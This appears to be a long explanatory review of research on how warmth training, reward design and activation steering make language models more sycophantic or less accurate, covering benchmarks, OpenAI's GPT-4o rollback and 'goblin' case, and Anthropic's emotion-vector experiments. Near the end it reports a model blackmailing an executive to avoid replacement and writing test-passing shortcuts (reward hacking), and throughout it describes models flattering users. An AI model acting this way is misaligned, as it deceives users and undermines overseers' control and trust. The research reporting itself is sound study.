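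The no-tone version kept the original responses. The warm version used Ibrahim's rewriting prompt. The adaptive version matched the tone to the request. It was direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when a user was mistaken, professional for medicine and other high-stakes subjects, and warm for emotional support. They fine-tuned three small models, each with about 8 billion weights, on each version. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, and a variant of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

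They then ran eleven tests, four of which are shown in the table. The honesty test, from the MASK benchmark, pressures a model to assert something false, for example by requesting an article that "proves" the Moon landing was a hoax. It then compares the model's response with the belief it gives when asked separately. Empathy is a score from 1 to 5 for responses to counselling questions. The other scores run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is one percentage point.

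| Test | Model | Original | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Llama | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Llama | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | Qwen3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | Llama | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
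| | Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Empathy (CounselBench) | Llama | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |
| | Qwen3 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |

No-tone and warm training each lowered Llama's score on common misconceptions by 9 points. On general knowledge, no-tone training lowered DeepSeek's score by 14 points and warm training lowered it by 5. Across MedQA and the three accuracy and honesty tests above, there are twelve comparisons between no-tone and warm models. The no-tone model scored lower in seven, the warm model scored lower in four, and one was a tie. On the GSM8K mathematics test, no-tone training lowered Llama's score from 0.39 to 0.25, while the warm version scored 0.41.

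Shi and colleagues have good grounds for saying that, for these models and these tests, the conversations caused most of the harm. If warmth were the main cause, the warm models should have been consistently worse than the no-tone ones. They were worse on general knowledge for Llama and Qwen3, by 4 points each, but that gap is not much larger than the chance variation expected with 500 questions.

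The results are much less informative about sycophancy. In the test, the model reads a description of a user with certain views on philosophy, language research or politics, then chooses between opinions. The original Llama sided with the user 96.3% of the time, so warm training had almost no room to increase sycophancy. The figure was 95.8% after no-tone training and 96.4% after warm training.

The test also includes opinion questions, so siding with the user isn't necessarily an error. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose counting a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less truthful or less well reasoned. Warmth and agreement alone don't meet that definition. Ibrahim's false-belief questions come closer to testing for it, because anyone can check whether the agreement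 made the answer wrong.

### Where warmth still did damage

Some of Shi and colleagues' results are hard to explain by the conversations alone. They built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests much more closely, many of them from the training portions of the same benchmarks. GPT-4o answered each prompt twice, once in a uniformly warm tone and once in the tone that suited the task.

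Warm training on this data left Llama's scores on common misconceptions and general knowledge unchanged, at 0.74 and 0.66. This supports the paper's argument, although practice on similar questions may have hidden some loss of accuracy. But Llama's honesty score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen3's from 0.31 to 0.22 and DeepSeek's from 0.68 to 0.55. The adaptive versions, trained on the same prompts, scored 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 respectively.

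The honesty test has only 125 items, so a difference of 7 or 8 points between two models could easily be chance. A fall of 23 points is much less likely to be chance, and so is the 29-point gap between the warm and adaptive versions of Qwen3. Poorly matched training data can't explain that gap, because both versions used the same prompts. Tone is the obvious explanation, but the adaptive data also included about 700 examples of firm responses meant to teach the model not to give in to users, which may explain some of the gap. A no-tone version of this second dataset would have helped to separate the two effects, but Shi's group did not make one.

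Prompting a model to be warm also lowered its accuracy. Compared with a minimal prompt, Ibrahim's warm system prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on common misconceptions from 0.743 to 0.579 and its score on open medical questions from 0.434 to 0.217. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so forgetting can't explain these drops. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge score from 0.732 to 0.620, but this may overstate the loss, because the test requires an exact match and a correct but chatty answer can fail it.

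The warm prompt also raised Llama's mathematics score from 0.390 to 0.646. Shi and colleagues suspect that the prompt's detail, rather than its warmth, helped a weak model organise its work. They conclude that any one tone suits some tasks and not others. This is reasonable, but it means that asking for warmth everywhere can make some answers less accurate.

A small reinforcement learning experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for empathy. A judge model scored how well each response understood the user, how warmly it was written and whether it met the user's needs. A smaller part of the reward covered qualities such as logic and accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against. After 500 training steps, the empathy score had risen from 3.59 to 3.92, while the general knowledge score had fallen from 0.35 to 0.29 and the honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20. Scores on mathematics and TruthfulQA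 stayed the same.

Both losses are small for tests of this size, and the honesty result in particular could be due to chance. The experiment covered one model and one training run, with no neutral reward for comparison. It is weak evidence against training for warmth, but it does show that rewarding empathy doesn't protect a model's accuracy.

### Why the two controls may disagree

Cold training left accuracy roughly unchanged or improved it, while no-tone training often reduced it. Neither research group ran the other's control, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

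One likely reason is that different models wrote the responses. The no-tone models were trained on answers that ChatGPT had given in 2023 or earlier, some of which were probably worse than the models' own. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the warm versions and then removed the warmth from them to make the cold ones. This rewriting may have improved the answers as well as changing their tone, which would also explain why warm training sometimes did less damage than no-tone training.

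The models also differed. The models trained to be cold were Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, all much larger than the 8-billion-weight models in Shi's experiments. Smaller models may lose old abilities more easily. In Ibrahim's experiment, only the smallest model did worse on MMLU. DeepSeek's model may have been especially vulnerable because it normally reasons at length before answering, and the ShareGPT responses contain no reasoning of that kind. Its mathematics score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after no-tone training.

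Shi's models also trained on about five times as much text as Ibrahim's (one pass through 15,870 conversations, compared with two passes through 1,617), at twice the learning rate. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies and allows a rough comparison. After Ibrahim's warm training, its error rate on plain questions rose by only 0.2 points. After Shi's, its score fell 9 points on common misconceptions and 6 on general knowledge. The heavier training may have caused so much general damage that any effect of tone was hard to see.

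Question format may matter most. Ibrahim's models answered in their own words, while Shi's tests of misconceptions and medical knowledge were multiple choice. A model trained to be agreeable might soften a correction in conversation and still pick the right letter. Ibrahim's warm models did nearly this, making more errors in open conversation while four of the five kept their MMLU scores. Shi's tests could therefore have missed part of the effect Ibrahim's group measured.

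No published experiment has yet compared original, no-tone, cold and warm versions of the same models on open questions, with and without false beliefs. For now, the most plausible reading is that both fine-tuning itself and warmth reduce accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on old chat logs can lower a small model's accuracy by several points, and Ibrahim and colleagues had no control for measuring how much this contributed to their 7.43-point effect. But the accuracy losses under warm prompts, and the gap between warm and adaptive training on identical prompts, suggest that warmth itself often reduces accuracy.

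### Emotional messages

The two groups also got different results for emotional users. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark, EMOFACT, by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 ordinary test questions, which gave 13,312 emotional versions. They tested the original Llama and DeepSeek models and the copies trained on the second, closer-matched dataset.

Ibrahim's warm models did much worse with sad users, but on EMOFACT, emotion had little effect on how the warm models handled common misconceptions. It lowered general knowledge scores by about the same amount in the warm Llama (5 points) and the original (4 points). The effect was larger on open medical questions, where emotional versions lowered the score in five of the six models. The largest fall was in the *original* Llama, from 0.43 to 0.29, and it sometimes pointed the user to crisis services instead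 of answering. Warm training on the closer-matched data reduced that problem.

Honesty scores rose in all six models when the message was emotional. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes models more careful, but a simpler explanation may be that the models sometimes responded to the emotion instead of the request. On the adaptive Llama, the gain was 37 points when the emotional sentence came after the request and 12 when it came before. If a request for an article about a fake Moon landing is followed by a line about despair, a model may respond to the despair and never write the article. It would then avoid asserting anything false without having become more honest.

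The training data, models and tests all differed from Ibrahim's, so these results don't directly contradict the finding about sadness. But they make it risky to assume that a user's sadness will make every warm model less accurate, and Ibrahim's own figures for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small were already a reason for caution. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that messages combining personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice.

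### Being warm only where it helps

If uniform warmth causes errors, a developer could try to train the model to be warm only in conversations that need it. In the ShareGPT experiment, this adaptive training gave higher honesty scores than warm training on Llama (0.70 against 0.42) and DeepSeek (0.72 against 0.57). It had no consistent advantage on general knowledge.

Adaptive training also made the models much less empathetic than warm training did. On counselling questions, where the adaptive models were supposed to be warm, Llama scored 3.36 after adaptive training and 4.28 after warm training. DeepSeek scored 3.32 and 4.49. All three adaptive models were less empathetic than the originals. The drop was small for Llama and DeepSeek, but Qwen3 fell from 3.95 to 3.16. So this experiment doesn't show that adaptive training kept the warmth and removed the errors. The adaptive models may have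 been more honest partly because they were less warm.

The second dataset gives better evidence. Here the adaptive and warm models had similar empathy scores, and the adaptive ones were more honest:

| Model | Empathy, warm | Empathy, adaptive | Honesty, warm | Honesty, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.61 | 3.57 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 3.56 | 3.69 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 3.64 | 3.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

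Training for an adaptive tone produced honesty scores 7 to 29 points higher than training for warmth, at roughly equal empathy. But both kinds of training barely raised empathy on Llama and DeepSeek and lowered it on Qwen3, so the comparison is weak evidence about very warm models. The counselling benchmark also contains only 100 different questions. When Shi and colleagues applied six other measures of empathy, the warm model scored higher than both the original and the adaptive model in 17 of 18 comparisons.

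A prompt telling Llama to put accuracy first and add warmth where appropriate, without agreeing with wrong claims or hedging correct answers, had a similar effect. Compared with the minimal prompt, it raised empathy from 3.47 to 3.78, honesty from 0.504 to 0.848 and accuracy on common misconceptions from 0.743 to 0.799. A model can therefore become somewhat warmer and more truthful at once. However, the fully warm prompt reached 4.67 on empathy, and nothing in these experiments was both that warm and as truthful as Llama with the accuracy-first prompt.

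Adaptive tone also left most of the sycophancy in place. In the best result from adaptive training, on Llama with the second dataset, the model still sided with the user's opinion about 90% of the time.

### Other tests of the same link

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) reused Ibrahim's warm rewriting on four small models. They found mixed effects on the models' resistance to harmful requests. Cheung and Yang argue that the training examples tie warmth to compliance, and that better examples can avoid this.

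Most of the models discussed so far are old by the standards of late 2026. *FIGS* (2026) covers newer ones and tests sycophancy over several turns of conversation. The researchers compared three conditions: no special prompt, a factual prompt with a neutral tone, and a prompt that asked for proportionate warmth but kept the factual prompt's rules about holding a position under pressure. They also counted how often each model failed at "calibrated validation", which roughly means recognising the user's feelings without overdoing it.

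The warm prompt with rules cut sycophancy by about half or more on all four models. Sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Validation failures stayed at or below their original level, occurring in at most 2 of 110 responses. For these models, clear rules about when to disagree greatly reduced sycophancy without any loss of warmth that the test could detect.

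The neutral prompt reduced sycophancy by another 5 to 18 points, but the models then failed at validation in 8% to 42% of cases. On Gemini, it removed a further 17.5 points of sycophancy and added 40.9 points of validation failures. Since the two prompts shared the same rules and differed mainly in tone, some of the extra reduction probably came from dropping the warmth. Even in recent models, warmth seems to add some sycophancy, but removing it entirely seems to cause a large increase in validation failures.

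*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports RL experiments that included a neutrally trained control. The researchers chose 20 values that preference data linked to sycophancy. For 19 of them, rewarding the value raised inappropriate agreement above the control's rate. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. Encouraging "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, while encouraging "realistic expectations" produced less than suppressing it. Training alone can't explain why the direction depends on the value. The researchers attribute the difference to the scoring instructions, which for some values reward agreeing with the user and for others penalise it.

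## Rewards that also pay for something unwanted

Reinforcement learning (RL), like supervised warmth training, can strengthen habits that nobody meant to teach. For an idealised form of RL, a short formula shows how much such a habit grows.

### Why a reward strengthens whatever goes with it

The usual RL objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin with a known result about the model that does best on this objective. It gives each response y the probability

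π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. In this formula β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight, which was itself called β earlier. A larger β now means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

Take any feature f of a response, such as flattery, with f = 1 if the response has it and f = 0 if not. The feature's rate is the sum of f(y)π(y) over all responses. Differentiating that sum with respect to β gives

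change in the rate per unit of β = average(f × r) − average(f) × average(r) = Cov(f, r)

with the averages taken over the model's responses at the current β. The covariance is positive whenever responses with the feature score higher, on average, than responses without it. The reason for the higher score makes no difference. If a feature has rate p, and responses with it earn Δ more on average, the covariance is p(1 − p)Δ.

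In an invented example, 10% of a model's responses contain some verbal habit, and those responses earn 0.1 more reward but are otherwise scored like the rest. The covariance between the habit and the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so at β = 5 the rate should rise by roughly 4.5 percentage points. The exact rise is slightly larger because the covariance grows as the habit spreads. Training multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(5 × 0.1) = 1.65, from 1 in 9 to about 1.65 in 9, which is a rate of 15.5%. If each new round of training starts from the last model, the rate reaches 23% after two rounds and 33% after three, more than triple the original rate, although most people wouldn't notice the difference in reward.

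Training can strengthen an unwanted habit even when the reward doesn't favour it. Suppose the reward favours only warmth, half of the starting model's responses are warm, and the model agrees with false beliefs in 30% of warm responses and 10% of plain ones. Training makes more responses warm, so agreement rises from 20% towards 30%. It can't go higher, because warm responses get the same reward whether or not they agree. If raters also prefer agreement for its own sake, the rate can exceed 30%.

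When optimisation is strong, a behaviour with a higher average reward can still become less common, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose corrections always score 0.3, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5%, which flatter the user brilliantly, score 3. Corrections have the higher average, 0.3 against 0.15. If the starting model agrees half the time, then at β = 0.2 agreement falls slightly, to 49.5%. At β = 2 it rises to 92%, and nearly all the agreeing responses are ones that score 3.

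Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score. The researchers then used the reward to choose the best of N responses from a model, a simple substitute for RL in which a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the same reward made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The scores predicted these changes even though the researchers had measured them on a different model's responses.

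### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one in March 2026.

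Goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explains part of the difference. But goblin mentions had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause.

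To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both these words and high scores.

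OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In the formula, each prompt has its own set of probabilities, so responses to other prompts shouldn't have changed. In practice one set of weights produces them all. As goblins increased under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, which is roughly what would have happened if the reward had applied everywhere. (This is a warning for inoculation prompting, a training method that relies on a prompt to keep an unwanted trait from spreading.)

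A habit that RL has made common can also spread through later training data, because developers often reuse a model's RL responses as SFT examples for the next model to imitate. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to tell it in its Codex prompt not to mention them.

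There is strong evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but the evidence about how they spread is less complete. OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, so some other change could have made the words more common under both kinds of prompt. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the habit in GPT-5.5 came from the reused examples. Mentions of goblins are also much easier to investigate than most side effects because a program can count them, while counting flattery takes a judge who can recognise it.

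### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, an OpenAI update had a side effect that was harder to count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and started restoring the previous version the next day.

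OpenAI's first report on the GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and acknowledged that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail about the training. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

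The covariance formula reproduces this effect, because the covariance of a feature with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward. If agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary reward and +0.03 with the thumbs reward, weights of 80% and 20% give a total of −0.010, and training reduces agreement. With equal weights the total is +0.005, and training increases agreement even though the primary reward still penalises it as much as before. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it was fair to call its explanation an early assessment.

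OpenAI was even less sure about memory. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* now provides some evidence of one. It tested 14 models with a short profile of the user placed directly before the question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and by 21 in GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect of real memories may differ.

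The update passed its tests because none of the tests that could have blocked its launch measured sycophancy. It scored well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up rates and preferences between responses, much the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to increase. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on such a test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' response was positive.

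Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned an optional early-testing phase for users, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests address the failure most directly, because a developer who rewards a model for user approval needs at least one measure of success that doesn't depend on approval.

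### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Researchers suspected that human ratings encourage sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors that a response would be chosen, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

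They also had the reward model used in training Claude 2 compare responses that corrected a user's misconception with responses that persuasively agreed with it. It preferred agreement to a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about how truth affects its preferences, because a correction without an explanation is also less helpful. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred agreement 45% of the time. Each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts, so this stress test doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary training.

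Optimising responses with this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. RL made the model more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses reduced repetition of such mistakes and agreement with wrong answers. The model was already sycophantic when RL began, so pretraining or SFT must also have contributed.

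*From Preference Data to Personalization* is the most useful update to this work because it separates deserved from undeserved agreement with the user. It grades responses in three sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF is the set that Sharma and colleagues used, Chatbot Arena contains votes by the public comparing models, and Community Alignment has ratings from people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

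| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the most common result was a tie. People who preferred the agreeable response were often right, because the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with wrong claims about morals and relationships, and even agreement with correct claims could teach a reward model that agreeing is generally good. *From Preference Data to Personalization* didn't train any models on these preferences, so how much this happens is unknown.

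The differences between datasets may be due to who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they also wrote the prompt, since people who hold a false belief tend to mark its correction as wrong. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up data from ChatGPT should be especially risky, because the rater is always the user who wrote the prompt.

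Many developers now use an AI judge in place of some human ratings, and a judge can pick up the same bias from its instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* asked Claude Opus to write scoring criteria for supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria rewarded responses that "validate" the user's views and penalised those that challenged the user. The criteria for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

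The RL experiments on 20 such values compared models rewarded for a value with models rewarded for its opposite. The gap in how often they agreed inappropriately grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The covariance formula predicts that such a gap will widen with more optimisation. At the end, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for the neutral control, a small increase given that the values were chosen for their link to sycophancy.

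### Rewarding warmth and accuracy together

If a reward for warmth also strengthens false agreement, the obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well, or to subtract something for false agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that would do the job. The corrected reward is

r − λ, if the response agrees with a user's false belief

r, otherwise

and λ is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. If agreement earns a constant bonus of 0.1, as the habit did in the first example, then λ = 0.1. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the original reward taught. It brings sycophancy back only to its starting level. Shapira and colleagues proved these properties mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty.

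OpenAI did something similar when training GPT-5. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as one of the training rewards. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. However, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement. The card also doesn't say whether the tests used a different scorer from the one used in training. If they used the same one, part of the improvement could come from responses that the scorer misjudges.

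Any such reward depends on whether a person or model can tell warm, accurate responses from warm, false ones. Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs in 10% of its responses, and raters give agreement a bonus of 0.1. The developers add 1 point for each response the raters judge accurate. The raters judge correctly 90% of the time on easy questions but can only guess on hard ones.

At β = 5, false agreement on the easy questions drops from 10% to about 2%. On the hard questions it rises to 15.5%, as it would with no accuracy reward. A test with equal numbers of each would show an average fall from 10% to 8.8%, making the training look modestly successful. Giving accuracy more weight wouldn't help with the hard questions, because the raters' guesses favour neither response. If the raters find a confident falsehood more convincing than the truth, the accuracy reward will encourage sycophancy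 too.

The human part of the experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that this limit is real. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up chose between a persuasive falsehood and a helpful correction. Most preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters had not written the prompts, so they had no belief of their own to defend. The judge in Shi and colleagues' empathy training, which had no reference answers, had a similar weakness.

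Developers can make a joint reward work on more questions by giving raters reference answers, search tools or expert help. This is easiest for facts and calculations, and much harder for a user's account of a quarrel or opinion of their own novel, where no reference answer exists and people may most want agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that automated detection also has problems. A response can endorse a belief by leaving things out, and RL tends to produce whatever forms of agreement the detector misses.

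### Making GPT-5 warmer

In August 2025, after users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI announced on X that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier". In the post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality.

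The claim is plausible, since OpenAI described the change as subtle and made it to a model recently trained against sycophancy. But the post gave no scores, sample size or description of the tests, and it didn't say how much warmer the model had become. Readers therefore can't tell whether the tests behind "no rise" would have detected a one-point increase or missed a five-point one. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that the company also didn't explain how praising what users type differs from sycophancy. The difference depends on whether the question deserves the praise, so a model that opens every response with "Good question" is flattering its users.

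The next warmer model came with more published data, but not about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the standard version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as "warmer by default". The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), has no sycophancy score. It does include two related tests, built from deliberately difficult conversations. One looks for responses that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, and the other covers users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Higher scores are better:

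| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |

The warmer model did slightly worse than its immediate predecessor and far better than the August version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the improvement in between came from the October update, which specifically trained the model to respond better to people in distress. Early measurements on real traffic also pointed to a small loss on emotional reliance and a small gain on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 had other changes besides its tone, so even the clearer losses may be unrelated to warmth.

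OpenAI has therefore published good evidence that it made GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but almost none that it then made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic again. A convincing test would compare two versions of GPT-5 that differ only in their training for warmth. The release notes list further changes of tone up to May 2026, including a more conversational GPT-5.2 in January and a more measured one in February, but give no sycophancy figure for any of them.

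## Steering emotions and personality traits

Steering offers a cleaner test of warmth than comparing successive versions of ChatGPT, because researchers can switch a vector on and off in one model without changing anything else. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports such experiments on the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding vectors for pleasant emotions made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher.

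### Finding the emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and asked Claude to write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. They ran the stories through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each emotion. The "desperate" vector, for instance, is the pattern typical of stories about desperate people.

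The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol and asks for advice, and the prompts differ only in the dose. As the dose became life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. The vectors also influenced which tasks Claude preferred. When researchers offered it pairs of tasks from a list of 64, adding the vector for a pleasant emotion while it read one option made it favour that option. Anthropic states that none of this shows whether Claude feels anything.

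### Less flattery, more harshness

In the full study, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting these vectors reduced sycophancy but made the responses harsher. The effect reversed with the direction of steering, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

Suppose a user shares a weak first novel and asks whether it is ready for literary agents. Adding a "loving" vector makes the model more likely to say that the book is wonderful, while subtracting it makes the model more likely to say that the prose is dull and offer no further help. A kind response could also explain why the book isn't ready and what to fix first, but a vector that increases kindness while reducing candour can't produce more of both.

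Subtracting the vector reduces sycophancy but increases harshness, and adding it does the opposite, so even the best coefficient is a compromise between the two. A developer who measured only one of these faults would see any change that reduced it as a pure improvement.

Similar effects appeared in experiments on four models from different families. Steering the models towards joy made them worse at resisting false claims in a prompt and less careful about privacy. Steering them towards anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak private information.

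### Calm helps elsewhere

Anthropic also tested the vectors on programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After a correct but slow attempt, it noticed that the numbers in all the tests shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. This is reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

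The "calm" vector makes Claude more honest about code and more flattering in conversation. Someone who tested it only on programming would conclude that it makes the model safer.

The results were similar in a test where the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. (The released version rarely blackmails anyone.)

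In these experiments, desperation didn't always show in the text. Subtracting "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts along with the cheating. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but sometimes with reasoning that read as composed and methodical, so a check on the model's tone could have missed the change.

Second, the effect of steering towards "angry" reversed as the steering strength increased. Moderate steering increased blackmail, while strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with. A straight line would therefore fit the blackmail rate poorly. The lower rate under strong steering isn't an improvement, since the model only switched to another way of harming the executive.

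### How the Big Five traits move together

Developers may want to adjust lasting traits as well as passing emotions. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 open models on each of these traits and measured the effect on the other four. They left one very small model out of the comparison because it responded to almost none of the steering.

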